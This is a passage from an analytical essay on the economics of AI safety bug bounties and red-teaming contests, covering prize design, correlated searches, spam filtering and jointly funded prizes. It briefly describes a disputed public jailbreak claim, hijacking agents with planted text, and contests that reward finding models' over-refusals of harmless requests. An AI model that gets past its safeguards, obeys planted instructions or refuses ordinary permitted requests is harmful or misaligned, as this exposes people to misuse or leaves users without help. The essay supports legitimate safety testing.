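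Morgan and colleagues mention a related experiment in which people chose between a large-prize and a small-prize Tullock contest. Entrants to the large-prize contest got the better return, which suggests that too few people chose it. If safety researchers behave the same way, a developer that raises its reward will attract fewer people from its rivals than equilibrium models predict.

### Advice about where to compete

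People can also end up in the wrong contest because they can't coordinate, even if they reason correctly. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, study how a platform might help by recommending contests to its workers. They assume that every worker maximises their own gain, and define a worker's *regret* as the most they could have added to that gain by choosing differently while everyone else made the same choices.

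Suppose four equally able researchers enter a $50,000 Tullock contest and a fifth, alone, enters one worth $25,000. Each of the four expects to gain $3,125 but would expect $6,250 by joining the fifth, so each has a regret of $3,125. If one of them moves, the three who stay expect $5,556 each and the two in the smaller contest expect $6,250 each. Nobody can then gain by moving, so regret is zero. Total effort also rises, from $37,500 to about $45,800, because the fifth researcher now has an opponent.

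Thach and colleagues propose placing workers one at a time, each in the contest that is best for them given who is already there. If each worker enters one contest, values all the contests equally and has linear costs, placing those with the highest values first always leaves everyone with zero regret. If the workers are also identical, and there are at least twice as many of them as contests, this placement maximises the total effort the platform receives.

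When workers differ in more ways, it is hard to know whom to place first. Thach and colleagues had a language model write and repeatedly improve a program that decides the order in which to place them. They compared it with a simpler procedure in which workers keep switching to whichever contest is best for them. In simulations with ten varied workers and three contests, one version of the program produced 15% more total effort than the simpler procedure and slightly reduced the worst-off worker's regret. With 60 workers, it produced 7% more effort and halved the worst-off worker's regret.

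The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In the easiest setting, the simpler procedure produced 5% more effort than the program and left no worker with any regret. With 30 varied workers and five contests, one version of the program increased both effort and regret, and another reduced both. All the workers were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would follow the advice. In the later rounds of Morgan and colleagues' experiment, students could see that the large contest paid better, but the number entering it barely rose. This suggests that people may need a specific recommendation as well as figures.

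For safety bounties, the adviser would also have to see every contest. Anthropic and OpenAI use different platforms, so neither platform can easily tell researchers which developer's programme is less crowded.

### Motives other than the prize

In Thach and colleagues' model, the value of winning can include reputation and skill as well as money. The theory can still hold when entrants have other motives, as long as they value them about equally. The effect of these motives depends on whether the benefit goes to everyone who takes part or only to the winner.

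Curiosity and enjoyment reward everyone who takes part. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* observes that many people already look for safety flaws and share them on Twitter for fun. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheremeta in which people spent effort to win a prize worth nothing, apparently because they liked winning. Access to unreleased models or safeguards also benefits all participants. Anthropic offered such access in 2024 alongside a cash reward, so we can't tell from its programme how much the access mattered.

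Suppose the earlier pool of 11 researchers is choosing between single prizes of $50,000 and $25,000, and everyone who enters the smaller contest also gets early access that they value at $5,000. In the model, this is the same as adding a $5,000 prize for every rank. It raises the smaller contest's share of the pool from 48% to 79%. But the strongest 5% of researchers still all choose the larger prize, compared with the strongest 6.7% without early access. Early access therefore attracts many ordinary testers but does little to attract the very best.

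Reputation goes mainly to people who find flaws, so it works like a larger first prize. If the winner of the $25,000 contest can publish the result and values this at $20,000, the $50,000 contest is sure to attract only about the strongest 1% of entrants. A developer with a smaller budget could therefore compete for the best researchers by letting them take public credit.

Developers also reward participation with further opportunities. OpenAI did not require past applicants to its GPT-5.5 biology bounty to reapply for the standing programme, and Anthropic opened its 2025 round with participants from the year before. A researcher might accept a loss on the first round for a chance at later rounds or paid testing work. These examples show what developers offer, but they are little evidence of how much researchers value it.

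Some developers expect people to report flaws without a promise of money. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that in May 2025 Anthropic opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks of its released models. On the form, Anthropic gave a test question and said it would contact successful submitters within seven days, but did not mention a reward.

The theory fits less well when people value these benefits differently. Two excellent, equally skilled researchers may choose different contests if one cares about publishing and the other about money. That would contradict Deng and colleagues' prediction that choices depend only on a person's rank in the pool.

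### A jailbreak announced in public

People who want recognition can also bypass the programmes. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what they said were the model's internal instructions.

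Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous uses, and that getting past the model's own refusals does not disable them. It added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

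Pliny published the finding instead of claiming a reward, but may not have given up any money. SecurityWeek mentions neither a reward for this finding nor an attempt to claim one. If Anthropic was right, the finding would not have met the standard for a universal jailbreak, so its expected reward was close to zero, while publishing brought immediate attention. A larger reward for universal jailbreaks would not have changed that comparison, but paying for lesser findings or crediting them publicly might have.

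Outsiders had little basis for settling the dispute because one side had screenshots, the other had an internal review, and no shared severity scale existed yet. Anthropic later drafted one with other companies. Its explanation is plausible and fairly detailed, but a researcher deciding where to take the next finding will notice that the company judging it has a stake in the verdict.

### What a posted $50,000 is worth

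An entrant has to find a flaw and then persuade the developer to pay for it. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI would accept it as one. The expected reward is

0.10 × 0.60 × $50,000 = $3,000,

compared with $5,000 if acceptance were certain. To this researcher, the posted $50,000 is worth the same as a guaranteed $30,000 for a valid finding. Anthropic's $35,000 would be more attractive if the researcher were equally likely to succeed there and sure of being paid. OpenAI's reward is the better one only if its chance of acceptance is more than 70% of Anthropic's.

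The 60% figure is invented, but entrants have several reasons to doubt that they will be paid. One is that a bounty's scope can change. When OpenAI raised its biology reward on 9 July 2026, it offered the new amount for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end 18 days later. It also told researchers to expect further notices about changes in scope. Someone who has spent weeks learning how one model behaves may find that the next behaves differently.

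The rules can also be unclear. OpenAI's announcement of its public Safety Bug Bounty required hijacking attacks to work at least half the time. The programme's rules, as quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact" but put the burden of proof on the researcher. An attack that works a third of the time and does great damage might qualify under the rules but not under the announcement.

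A cautious entrant may also treat discretionary awards for partial success as worth nothing. The developer then pays for partial successes without getting the extra effort that a published price would have encouraged.

Secrecy agreements make all this worse because they can deprive researchers of public credit and make it harder for them to learn from each other whether a developer pays fairly. The forum essay says that bug bounties in general have a poor reputation for paying fairly. Suppose OpenAI accepted 90% of valid findings but entrants assumed it accepted 60%. Its $50,000 reward would attract no more people than a $33,333 reward would if they knew the true rate. The essay suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected findings, with reasons and amounts, in as much detail as is safe. For a developer that already pays fairly, this would be a cheap way to make its reward more attractive.

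### Whether experience corrects mistakes

Defenders of equilibrium models usually argue that the models can work even if some entrants miscalculate. If some overestimate their chances and others underestimate them, the errors may cancel out. Entrants who repeatedly lose money should learn or leave, so those who remain should behave roughly as the theory predicts.

Some evidence supports this. Morgan and colleagues describe experiments by Kahneman in which the value of entering a market depended only on how many others entered. The number who entered was very close to the prediction, although nobody coordinated them. In an earlier contest study they list, inexperienced people overspent by 47% and experienced people by only 11%. The theory also fitted experienced users better on Taskcn.

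But experience seems to improve people's choice of effort more than their decisions about entry. Participants in Buyukboyaci's experiment chose the equilibrium level of effort about eight percentage points more often in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20, but their choice between the contests hardly changed. In the second half of Morgan and colleagues' experiment, 85% of the people who entered the small contest most often could expect to earn less from it than the certain payment.

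In the large contest, average spending ended up close to or below the prediction, yet total spending still exceeded the whole prize in almost a fifth of the last ten rounds. A developer running one biology challenge can't rely on the average as a platform running hundreds of contests could, because its result depends on what a few entrants happen to do.

Learning is also slower outside the laboratory. The Nottingham students played 50 rounds in just over an hour and saw everyone's spending and earnings after each round. Someone looking for universal jailbreaks may enter two or three rounds a year, most of which nobody wins, and may never learn how much time the others spent. The defence therefore seems reasonable for security researchers who submit reports to many programmes every month, but much weaker for a biologist entering their first jailbreak challenge.

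## Entrants whose work is not independent

Entrants may also all try the same thing, contrary to the models' assumptions. In the first-finder example, each extra researcher raises the chance of discovery because the searches are independent.

Entrants' skills are correlated when something makes many of them more skilled at once, such as a new technique that spreads through the pool. Their searches are correlated when they try the same things and so succeed or fail together. Entrants may also work in teams or copy each other's findings.

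Correlated skill can strengthen the case for one prize. Suppose a researcher in the earlier pool of 11 thinks each rival has a 10% chance of being in the contest and ahead. If the rivals are independent, a single prize of $50,000 is worth $17,400 to this researcher, and two prizes of $25,000 are worth $18,400. Now suppose that half the time a new technique has spread, giving each rival a 20% chance of being ahead, and half the time it hasn't and nobody is ahead. The average is still 10%, but the single prize is now worth $27,700 and the two prizes only $17,200. Strong rivals arrive together, so the researcher more often faces none at all. (Someone who has just learned the technique should be less hopeful, since others have probably learned it too.)

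### Five researchers with one tool

Correlated search does more damage because it reduces the number of different approaches. If five researchers each have an independent 0.2 chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 0.672. If they all rely on the same tool and succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.2, the same as for one researcher. If three use one tool and two use another, and the tools succeed independently, it is 0.36, the same as for two independent researchers.

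With a $50,000 reward for the first finder, each of the five researchers now expects $2,000, compared with $6,723 if their searches were independent. If a search costs $4,000, only two researchers take part instead of eleven, and the second doesn't raise the chance of discovery. Doubling the reward would bring in three more researchers but leave that chance at 20%. With independent searches, doubling the reward would raise the number of researchers from 11 to 24 and the chance of discovery from 91% to over 99%.

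Paying only the first finder gives researchers a reason to use different tools. A sixth researcher who uses the same tool as the other five expects $1,667. One who uses an unrelated tool with the same 20% chance of success expects $8,333, because usually no rival will have found the flaw too. Even an unrelated tool with a 4% chance would pay as well as the popular one. But researchers can respond to this incentive only if they know what tools the others are using, and non-disclosure agreements make that harder to find out.

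The argument for a single reward also depends on researchers searching independently. When they do, a second reward for the same flaw often goes unclaimed, which makes the bounty less attractive. If they all succeed or fail together, the second reward is claimed whenever the first is, so splitting the money doesn't change each researcher's expected reward. The developer still gains nothing from splitting it, because the second report describes the same discovery. A developer worried about correlated searches would do better to reserve some money for flaws found by a different method, although it would then have to judge which methods really differ.

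Before AI tools became common, people who searched for software flaws seldom found the same ones quickly. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites RAND data in which under 1% of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years. The best recent evidence that this has changed comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought that others would probably have found them if Anthropic hadn't, because so many people now have capable tools (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). He did not measure this, but in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) he also describes receiving very detailed duplicate reports.

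### Teams and copying

A team can avoid repeating work. If five researchers with the same tool search separately at a cost of $4,000 each, each loses $2,000 on average. As a team, they would run the tool once and expect to gain $6,000 in total. If their approaches are independent, forming a team doesn't change what each expects to earn, but it spreads the risk.

Teams may also build tools that others lack. According to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), skilled engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with their own AI tools. They found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. A developer that counted Aisle as one entrant would greatly underestimate how much searching the team did.

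Paying the first report protects a discoverer from copying only if they report at once. Suppose a researcher has a technique that works on some questions and needs another week to make it universal. If there is a 30% chance that someone else picks up the technique and reports first, a $50,000 reward is worth $35,000 to the researcher, even if success is otherwise certain. A published reward for partial success would let them register a claim early. Without one, they have good reason to keep the technique secret, which protects their reward but stops others from building on the work.

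### When a report costs almost nothing to write

In an all-pay contest, the cost of effort limits entry. AI-written reports remove much of that limit and shift the cost to the organiser's reviewers. Suppose a speculative report has a 1% chance of earning $500. Nobody would send it if writing it by hand took $100 worth of time, but if an AI tool can write it for $1, the sender makes an average profit of $4. If each report takes $100 worth of a reviewer's time, the organiser spends an average of $10,000 on reviewing for each $500 reward it pays.

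Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. The project had concluded that the money created "too strong incentives" to report problems in bad faith, including invented ones, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account.

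Reports kept arriving after the reward ended, and by April they came at about twice the 2025 rate. Their quality had improved, however. Curl confirmed about 15% or 16% as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the AI surge, and more of the rest described real bugs. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over one weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. Each report takes hours or days to assess (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five full-time reviewers.

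Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of the reports submitted in recent years were clearly below high severity. From 26 October, curl asked people to post these publicly so that others could help assess them, keeping only serious reports private.

AI tools were getting better when the reward ended, so only a very large improvement in the quality of reports would show that removing the financial reason to invent flaws had helped. The number of reports is more informative. When reports take almost no effort, people may submit them just for the credit, and a developer can't count on lower rewards to keep the volume down.

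GitHub, a code-hosting platform, has kept paying rewards, but since 27 July 2026 it has treated established researchers separately from everyone else.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public rewards are at most half what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub (2026) invites researchers to the VIP tier once they have made one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A newcomer's second high-severity finding therefore earns $5,000 and the chance to earn an extra $15,000 for each later one. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions. In May, GitHub had already begun to require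 a working demonstration of each flaw and to reward minor improvements with merchandise instead of money. It welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked the result.

In March 2026, Google began to demand stronger proof from people reporting flaws in its open-source software (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). On 1 October, it went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, where rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in early 2027. The pause does not cover reports about the software supply chain, and Google's separate programme for AI flaws remains open (Poireault, 2026,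 *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Google complained about invalid reports, while curl by then was struggling with accurate ones. This difference is consistent with money attracting bad reports, because Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. But the two also cover different software and may judge validity differently.

### How closely safety bounties resemble these cases

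OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is the closest match. Anyone can submit a report, and reviewers have to run a hijacking attack repeatedly to check that it works often enough to qualify. Even with 20 runs per attack, they would wrongly pass about a quarter of attacks that work only 40% of the time. A large number of plausible reports would take a lot of work to check, but there is no public sign of this happening so far.

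The biology programmes are better protected from spam because they vet entrants and test each method on set questions. Entrants can't hide a failed attempt behind a polished report, although someone with the right expertise may still have to judge the answers.

Correlated search could be a bigger problem for AI safety bounties than for curl. Curl had dozens of undiscovered vulnerabilities, so two people with the same tool might still report different ones. A programme with one challenge and one safeguard offers far less variety. If most accepted applicants generate their attempts with the same AI model, a developer could mistake a few hundred near-identical searches for strong evidence that its safeguard works.

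### A model of anti-spam rules

Platforms have responded to the flood of reports with rules that make reporting harder. Oyama and colleagues ask whether these rules help the software company, or *vendor*, that runs a bounty. The players in their model are the vendor, expert researchers, less expert researchers who find only minor flaws, and attackers. Experts and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The platform isn't a player, and its rules appear only as a fixed cost of taking part, which the paper calls friction.

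The vendor first posts a reward. Experts see the reward and the friction, and join until the expected gain from searching just covers the friction. Experts and attackers then choose how hard to search. A vendor's expected cost is

damage from attackers + rewards paid + β × total search effort by experts,

where β is the burden of reviewing the reports that a unit of effort produces. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules never deter them.

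In the paper's main example, higher friction cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total search falls by 60%. Attackers then find more of the flaws first. The vendor's cost changes by about

1.18 − 5.6β,

in the model's own units. The first term is the increase in damage minus the saving on rewards, and the second is the saving on review. The rules therefore hurt the vendor if β is below 0.211 and help it if β is higher. This threshold rises with the cost of a breach. When a breach costs a third as much, the threshold is 0.118, so a vendor with more to lose needs a heavier review burden before the rules are worthwhile.

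The result assumes that the vendor leaves its reward unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its reward never gains from the rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by offering less. If the platform adds friction anyway, the vendor can raise its reward to win back some researchers. At a β of 0.2, doing so keeps 42% of the original number of researchers, but total cost still rises by 3%.

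Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that uses a vendor's own records. The rules have certainly helped if they save more on rewards and review than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. If a breach costs $1 million and the vendor receives two fewer such reports a year, the rules must save more than $2 million a year to pass. Rules that fail the test may still have helped, because attackers might not have found the two unreported flaws.

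Although the paper studies spam, its model includes no worthless reports. The number of reports rises with genuine search effort, and each report costs the same to review. The model therefore doesn't capture the rules' intended benefit of deterring worthless reports while keeping useful ones. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a precise filter for bad reports would be better than a barrier that applies to everyone.

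The numbers are also illustrative, and a smaller gain for attackers can turn the harm into a benefit even if the review burden stays the same. In safety testing, there may be no race with attackers, because they can't search for flaws in a safeguard that a developer has not yet released. The harm from losing testers then comes later. The result is also weaker when researchers' searches are correlated, because losing one researcher matters little if others are running the same tool.

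### Restricting entry to the best

Invitation-only programmes don't charge applicants for taking part, but exclude most of them. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a version of Moldovanu and Sela's model. The organiser knows how applicants rank by skill and admits a chosen number from the top. Entrants know that they were admitted but not where they rank. The paper's main theorem is that every admitted entrant works less hard than if the organiser had let everyone in.

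This otherwise strong argument against vetting seems to rest on an error about what entrants believe. Suppose three people apply, with skill uniform between 0 and 1, and the organiser admits the top two. An applicant of median skill has a three-in-four chance of being in the top two and a one-in-four chance of being the best, so once admitted, they have a one-in-three chance of being the best. The paper's formula gives one in five because it leaves out what entrants can infer about their rivals from being admitted.

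With the correct chances, the result reverses for a single prize. An applicant of skill s is admitted with probability 1 − (1 − s)², or s(2 − s). In the open contest, effort rises with skill at the rate 2s². Dividing this by the chance of admission gives the rate for admitted entrants, 2s/(2 − s), which is higher at every skill below 1.

| Skill | Effort if all three enter | Top two only, by the paper's formula | Top two only, corrected |
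|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.151 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.235 | 0.380 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.614 | 0.773 |

Total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.62, although one applicant now does nothing. The middling entrant tries harder because only one opponent remains, and the most able entrant must then work harder too. Vetting can therefore raise total effort if the organiser offers one prize and can rank applicants correctly.

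In practice, developers can't observe entrants' skill and have to judge it from experience and past results. More effort also doesn't always lead to more discoveries. If 11 researchers search independently with a 0.2 chance each, admitting only five lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 91% to 67%. If the six left out all use the same tool as someone who was admitted, excluding them doesn't lower the chance. Excluding a stranger with an unusual approach lowers it most, and that person is also the hardest to recognise from an application.

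### Deposits, reputation limits and invitations

Requiring a deposit discourages bad reports by making the sender risk money. Cantina, a bounty platform, keeps the deposit if a submission is spam or low-effort AI output and refunds it if the report was wrong but made in good faith. In the earlier example, the speculative sender gains $4 per report, so a $5 deposit that they lose 99% of the time is enough to deter them. A careful researcher with a 5% risk of being mistaken for a spammer loses only 25 cents on average. But the deposit has to rise with the reward, and larger deposits exclude people with little money or no convenient way to pay. Deposits also don't deter accurate duplicates, which were a large part of curl's later problem.

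Reputation limits restrict people who have no record. Immunefi, another platform, allows newcomers one report every 24 hours until they have earned a reward, while the Node.js software project blocks researchers with no record. GitHub's compromise of four initial submissions is still fairly tight. If about 15% of a newcomer's reports were confirmed, as is average for curl, there would be a 52% chance that none of the first four was a vulnerability. These limits also do little to stop someone who can open new accounts, unless the platform checks identities.

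| Method | What it prevents | Who may be wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Large numbers of reports with little chance of success | People who can't easily pay, or who don't trust the organiser's verdict |
| Reputation limit | Repeated bad reports from one account | Newcomers whose first few reports fail |
| Invitation only | Nearly all unsolicited reports | Capable people with no record or contacts |

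Whether to admit strangers depends on how often they find something that nobody else would. If reviewing a report costs $100 and finding a severe flaw is worth $50,000 to the developer before it pays any reward, a public programme covers its review costs when more than one report in 500 reveals such a flaw. For a flaw worth $1 million, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. In 2024, after Google raised its rewards, a few productive newcomers supplied much of the extra output, which suggests that admitting strangers can be worthwhile. But those newcomers arrived before the flood of reports in 2026, and finding people like them would now mean reading many more reports.

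For universal jailbreaks, a developer could avoid much of this reading by testing submissions automatically before a person looks at them. Anthropic's public form, which gives a test question, is a step toward this. Strangers could submit anything, and reviewers would see only the methods that worked. That comes close to the precise filter that Oyama and colleagues prefer, provided the test doesn't reject methods that need some skill to reproduce. Such a test would be harder to build for hijacked agents, because testing each attack may require its own website, documents and user account.

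## Flaws shared by several developers and jointly funded prizes

In the contest models, each organiser values only the effort that goes into its own contest. That makes sense if developers have no flaws in common. If a rival's AI system has the same flaw, a report to one developer may protect both, but the developer that pays for the report has no reason to count the rival's benefit. Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws affect many AI systems, although nobody seems to know how common such flaws are.

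### Two developers and one flaw

Suppose two developers would each lose $100,000 if a flaw that their models share stayed hidden. Spending another $10,000 on rewards would raise the chance of discovery by 8 percentage points. A developer that paid the full amount would save $8,000 on average, leaving it $2,000 worse off. Both developers face this choice, so neither pays. Yet the extra $10,000 would save the two of them $16,000 on average, a net gain of $6,000. If they split the cost, each would pay $5,000 and have an average net gain of $3,000.

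The $10,000 is extra average spending, not an increase in the advertised reward. If a developer that pays only on discovery raises its reward from $50,000 to $60,000, and the chance of discovery then rises from 50% to 58%, its average payment rises by $9,800, from $25,000 to $34,800.

A more effective reward doesn't remove the problem. If the $10,000 raised the chance of discovery by 12 points, either developer would gain $2,000 by paying alone, but $12,000 if the other paid instead. If a second payment would add nothing, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each pays with a probability of one in six. Waiting is then worth a sixth of $12,000, or $2,000, the same as paying. The chance that neither pays is 69%.

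These examples assume that both models have the flaw and that both developers learn of it. Let s be the chance that a flaw in one model also exists in the rival's, and r the chance that the rival then hears about it in time to repair it. In the original example, the extra $10,000 saves the two developers

$8,000 × (1 + sr),

which is more than it costs only if sr is above 0.25. If half of all flaws are shared, more than half of the reports about them must reach the rival. If only a fifth are shared, joint funding isn't worthwhile even when every report does.

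### Rewards that mostly move researchers

Now suppose the two models have different flaws. Adding $10,000 to one developer's reward raises its chance of discovery by 15 percentage points but lowers its rival's by 12, because most of the additional searching is diverted from the rival's model. That developer gains a net $5,000, and the rival loses $12,000. The rival has the same reason to raise its own reward. If both add $10,000, each raises its chance of discovery by only 3 points and is $7,000 worse off than if neither had.

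A developer deciding alone considers only the change in its own chance of discovery, but two developers deciding together would add up the changes for both.

| Flaws | Source of the extra searching | Own chance of discovery | Rival's chance | Gain to the developer that pays | Gain to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with reports passed on | New | +8 points | +8 points | −$2,000 | +$6,000 |
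| Separate | Mostly the rival's programme | +15 points | −12 points | +$5,000 | −$7,000 |
| Separate | New | +15 points | 0 | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Shared, with reports passed on | Mostly the rival's programme | +3 points | +3 points | −$7,000 | −$4,000 |

In the last row, moving a researcher from one programme to the other harms nobody, because both developers hear about the flaw either way. But it achieves very little, so the money spent on it is mostly wasted.

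When the pool of researchers is fixed, developers compete for it in a Tullock contest, with rewards in place of effort. Suppose the pool's searching is worth $160,000 to whoever receives it, and two developers get shares of it in proportion to what they spend on rewards. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of the value, or $40,000, and gets half the searching. Each would still get half if both spent only $10,000.

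This is too much spending from the developers' point of view, but the $60,000 they could save would come out of researchers' pay, and paying researchers well is not in itself a waste. The real losses come when a higher reward draws researchers away from a model that needs testing more, or makes them race to report the same flaw. Lower rewards might also drive researchers out of the work, in which case the pool of researchers would not be fixed.

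### Which case applies

Much depends on whether developers pass reports on to one another, and Longpre and colleagues found that by default they don't. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects five developers has to report it five times, on forms that ask for different things. The forms in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher send one standard report to several developers and registries at once. If developers adopt it, it could raise r cheaply, without a joint prize.

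Separate rewards already give finders some reason to report a shared flaw to more than one developer. A universal jailbreak that worked on both developers' models could in principle earn $50,000 from OpenAI and $35,000 from Anthropic, without any agreement between the companies. But a non-disclosure agreement with one developer may prevent a researcher from reporting the same method to the other, and a developer that offers no reward must rely on goodwill.

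Timing also matters, because attackers may learn about the flaw if the first developer publishes it before its rival has repaired it. If publication raised the rival's expected loss by $50,000, the 8-percentage-point increase in the chance of discovery would cost the rival $4,000 instead of saving it $8,000.

The developers' safeguards also differ greatly in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, tested under identical conditions. It reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. A weak model must therefore have flaws that a strong one lacks. A strong model is less likely to have flaws that a weak one lacks, since a method that gets past the strongest safeguards may well get past the others.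 If so, less careful developers gain more from their careful rivals' bounties than the careful ones gain from theirs, and careful developers have the least reason to share the cost of a common prize equally.

The hardest fact to establish is whether extra searching for flaws is new or diverted from a rival, because no published data track researchers from one AI developer to another.

Shared flaws have much less effect on how a developer should divide its reward. In the earlier example with three entrants and two organisers, suppose one organiser values effort in its rival's contest as highly as effort in its own. If both offer a single prize, total effort across the two contests is 0.375. If that organiser switches to two equal prizes, its rival gets a little more effort, but the total falls to 0.249. In this example, the organiser should keep its single prize whether or not its rival does,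 and however much weight it gives to the rival's contest.

### Gray Swan's pooled contests

Several developers fund a *pooled contest*, which covers models from more than one of them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers, has run several. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes its largest, which it launched on 20 October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents with planted text. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November.

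If the four sponsors paid equal shares, each contributed $75,000 to a contest with four times that much prize money, and entrants didn't have to choose between the four companies. Combining budgets should also increase effort if the same people would enter either way. In the earlier pool of 11, one contest with the combined budget produced a quarter more effort than two separate ones, for the same reason that a single organiser gains nothing by dividing its budget between contests.

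In 2025, Gray Swan ran a pooled contest with $170,000 in prizes, supported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (Gray Swan, 2025). It promised $500 to each of the 20 entrants who submitted the most valid and distinct over-refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. It also promised $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to get past a safeguard, and offered the ten entrants with the most successes overall a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or the institute.

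Twenty prizes of $500 make an equal-prize contest, the structure that Deng and colleagues recommend to an organiser that wants many qualified entrants. The $100 awards encourage broad entry even more, since newcomers didn't have to compete with veterans for them. But these two sets of awards made up only about 9% of the prize money, and the $300,000 contest of 2026 may have followed quite different rules.

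The scoring rules required each of an entrant's over-refusals to be different, even across models, so showing that six models refused the same harmless request counted only once. This discouraged padding, but it also gave entrants no reason to check whether models shared a flaw. A small bonus for each additional model affected would have encouraged them to check.

Gray Swan's sponsors share some of what they learn. Researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes were among those who wrote an analysis of an earlier contest of the same kind (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, describes the paper as a joint product of the institutes, Gray Swan and several developers. But a joint paper may appear long after the contest, and a developer needs the details of a flaw quickly to repair it before attackers find it.

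Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to test the leading models has shrunk. When the contests began in September 2024, most entrants tried to trick chatbots, and the best of them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes far more technical skill. The online community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would have if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested.

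Gray Swan sells testing, so it has some interest in describing testers as scarce. However, its own figures show that far fewer people succeed than enter. In a later contest, held from 16 to 27 November, apparently 1,179 of 4,508 entrants got past at least one safeguard, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

When fewer people are able to find flaws, a developer that raises its reward is more likely to be taking searchers from a rival, which strengthens the case for a joint prize. Training also becomes more valuable. Gray Swan now offers easier challenges for beginners, certificates they can show to employers, and a route into paid testing. A developer that funded such training on its own would probably spend too little, because the people it trained could then work for its rivals. Developers therefore have reason to fund training jointly too.

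### The report that led to a severity scale

Developers can also cooperate on how to judge flaws without sharing a prize. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks followed a disagreement about how serious one report was. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of 11 June 2026 about a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's new models, sources told Axios. The export controls that followed barred only foreign nationals from the models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately.

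Anthropic argued from its own tests that weaker models could do the same work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists could produce such code too. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

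The episode shows that a flaw can harm one developer even when its rivals' models can produce the same output. Anthropic's main model was unavailable for more than two weeks, while GPT-5.5 was not subject to the order. A rival may gain customers then, which would give it less reason to help pay for finding the developer's flaws. But the rival may also lose if the government responds by restricting every developer. The $100,000 loss in the two-developer example should include effects like these as well as the damage attackers do.

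In early July, Anthropic published the scale, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale should help companies and governments discuss the risks of a jailbreak. Reviewers assign level 0 if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. Otherwise, the four scores determine the level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, the developer can't fix the flaw quickly or the flaw becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws.

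### How common grading could make rewards comparable

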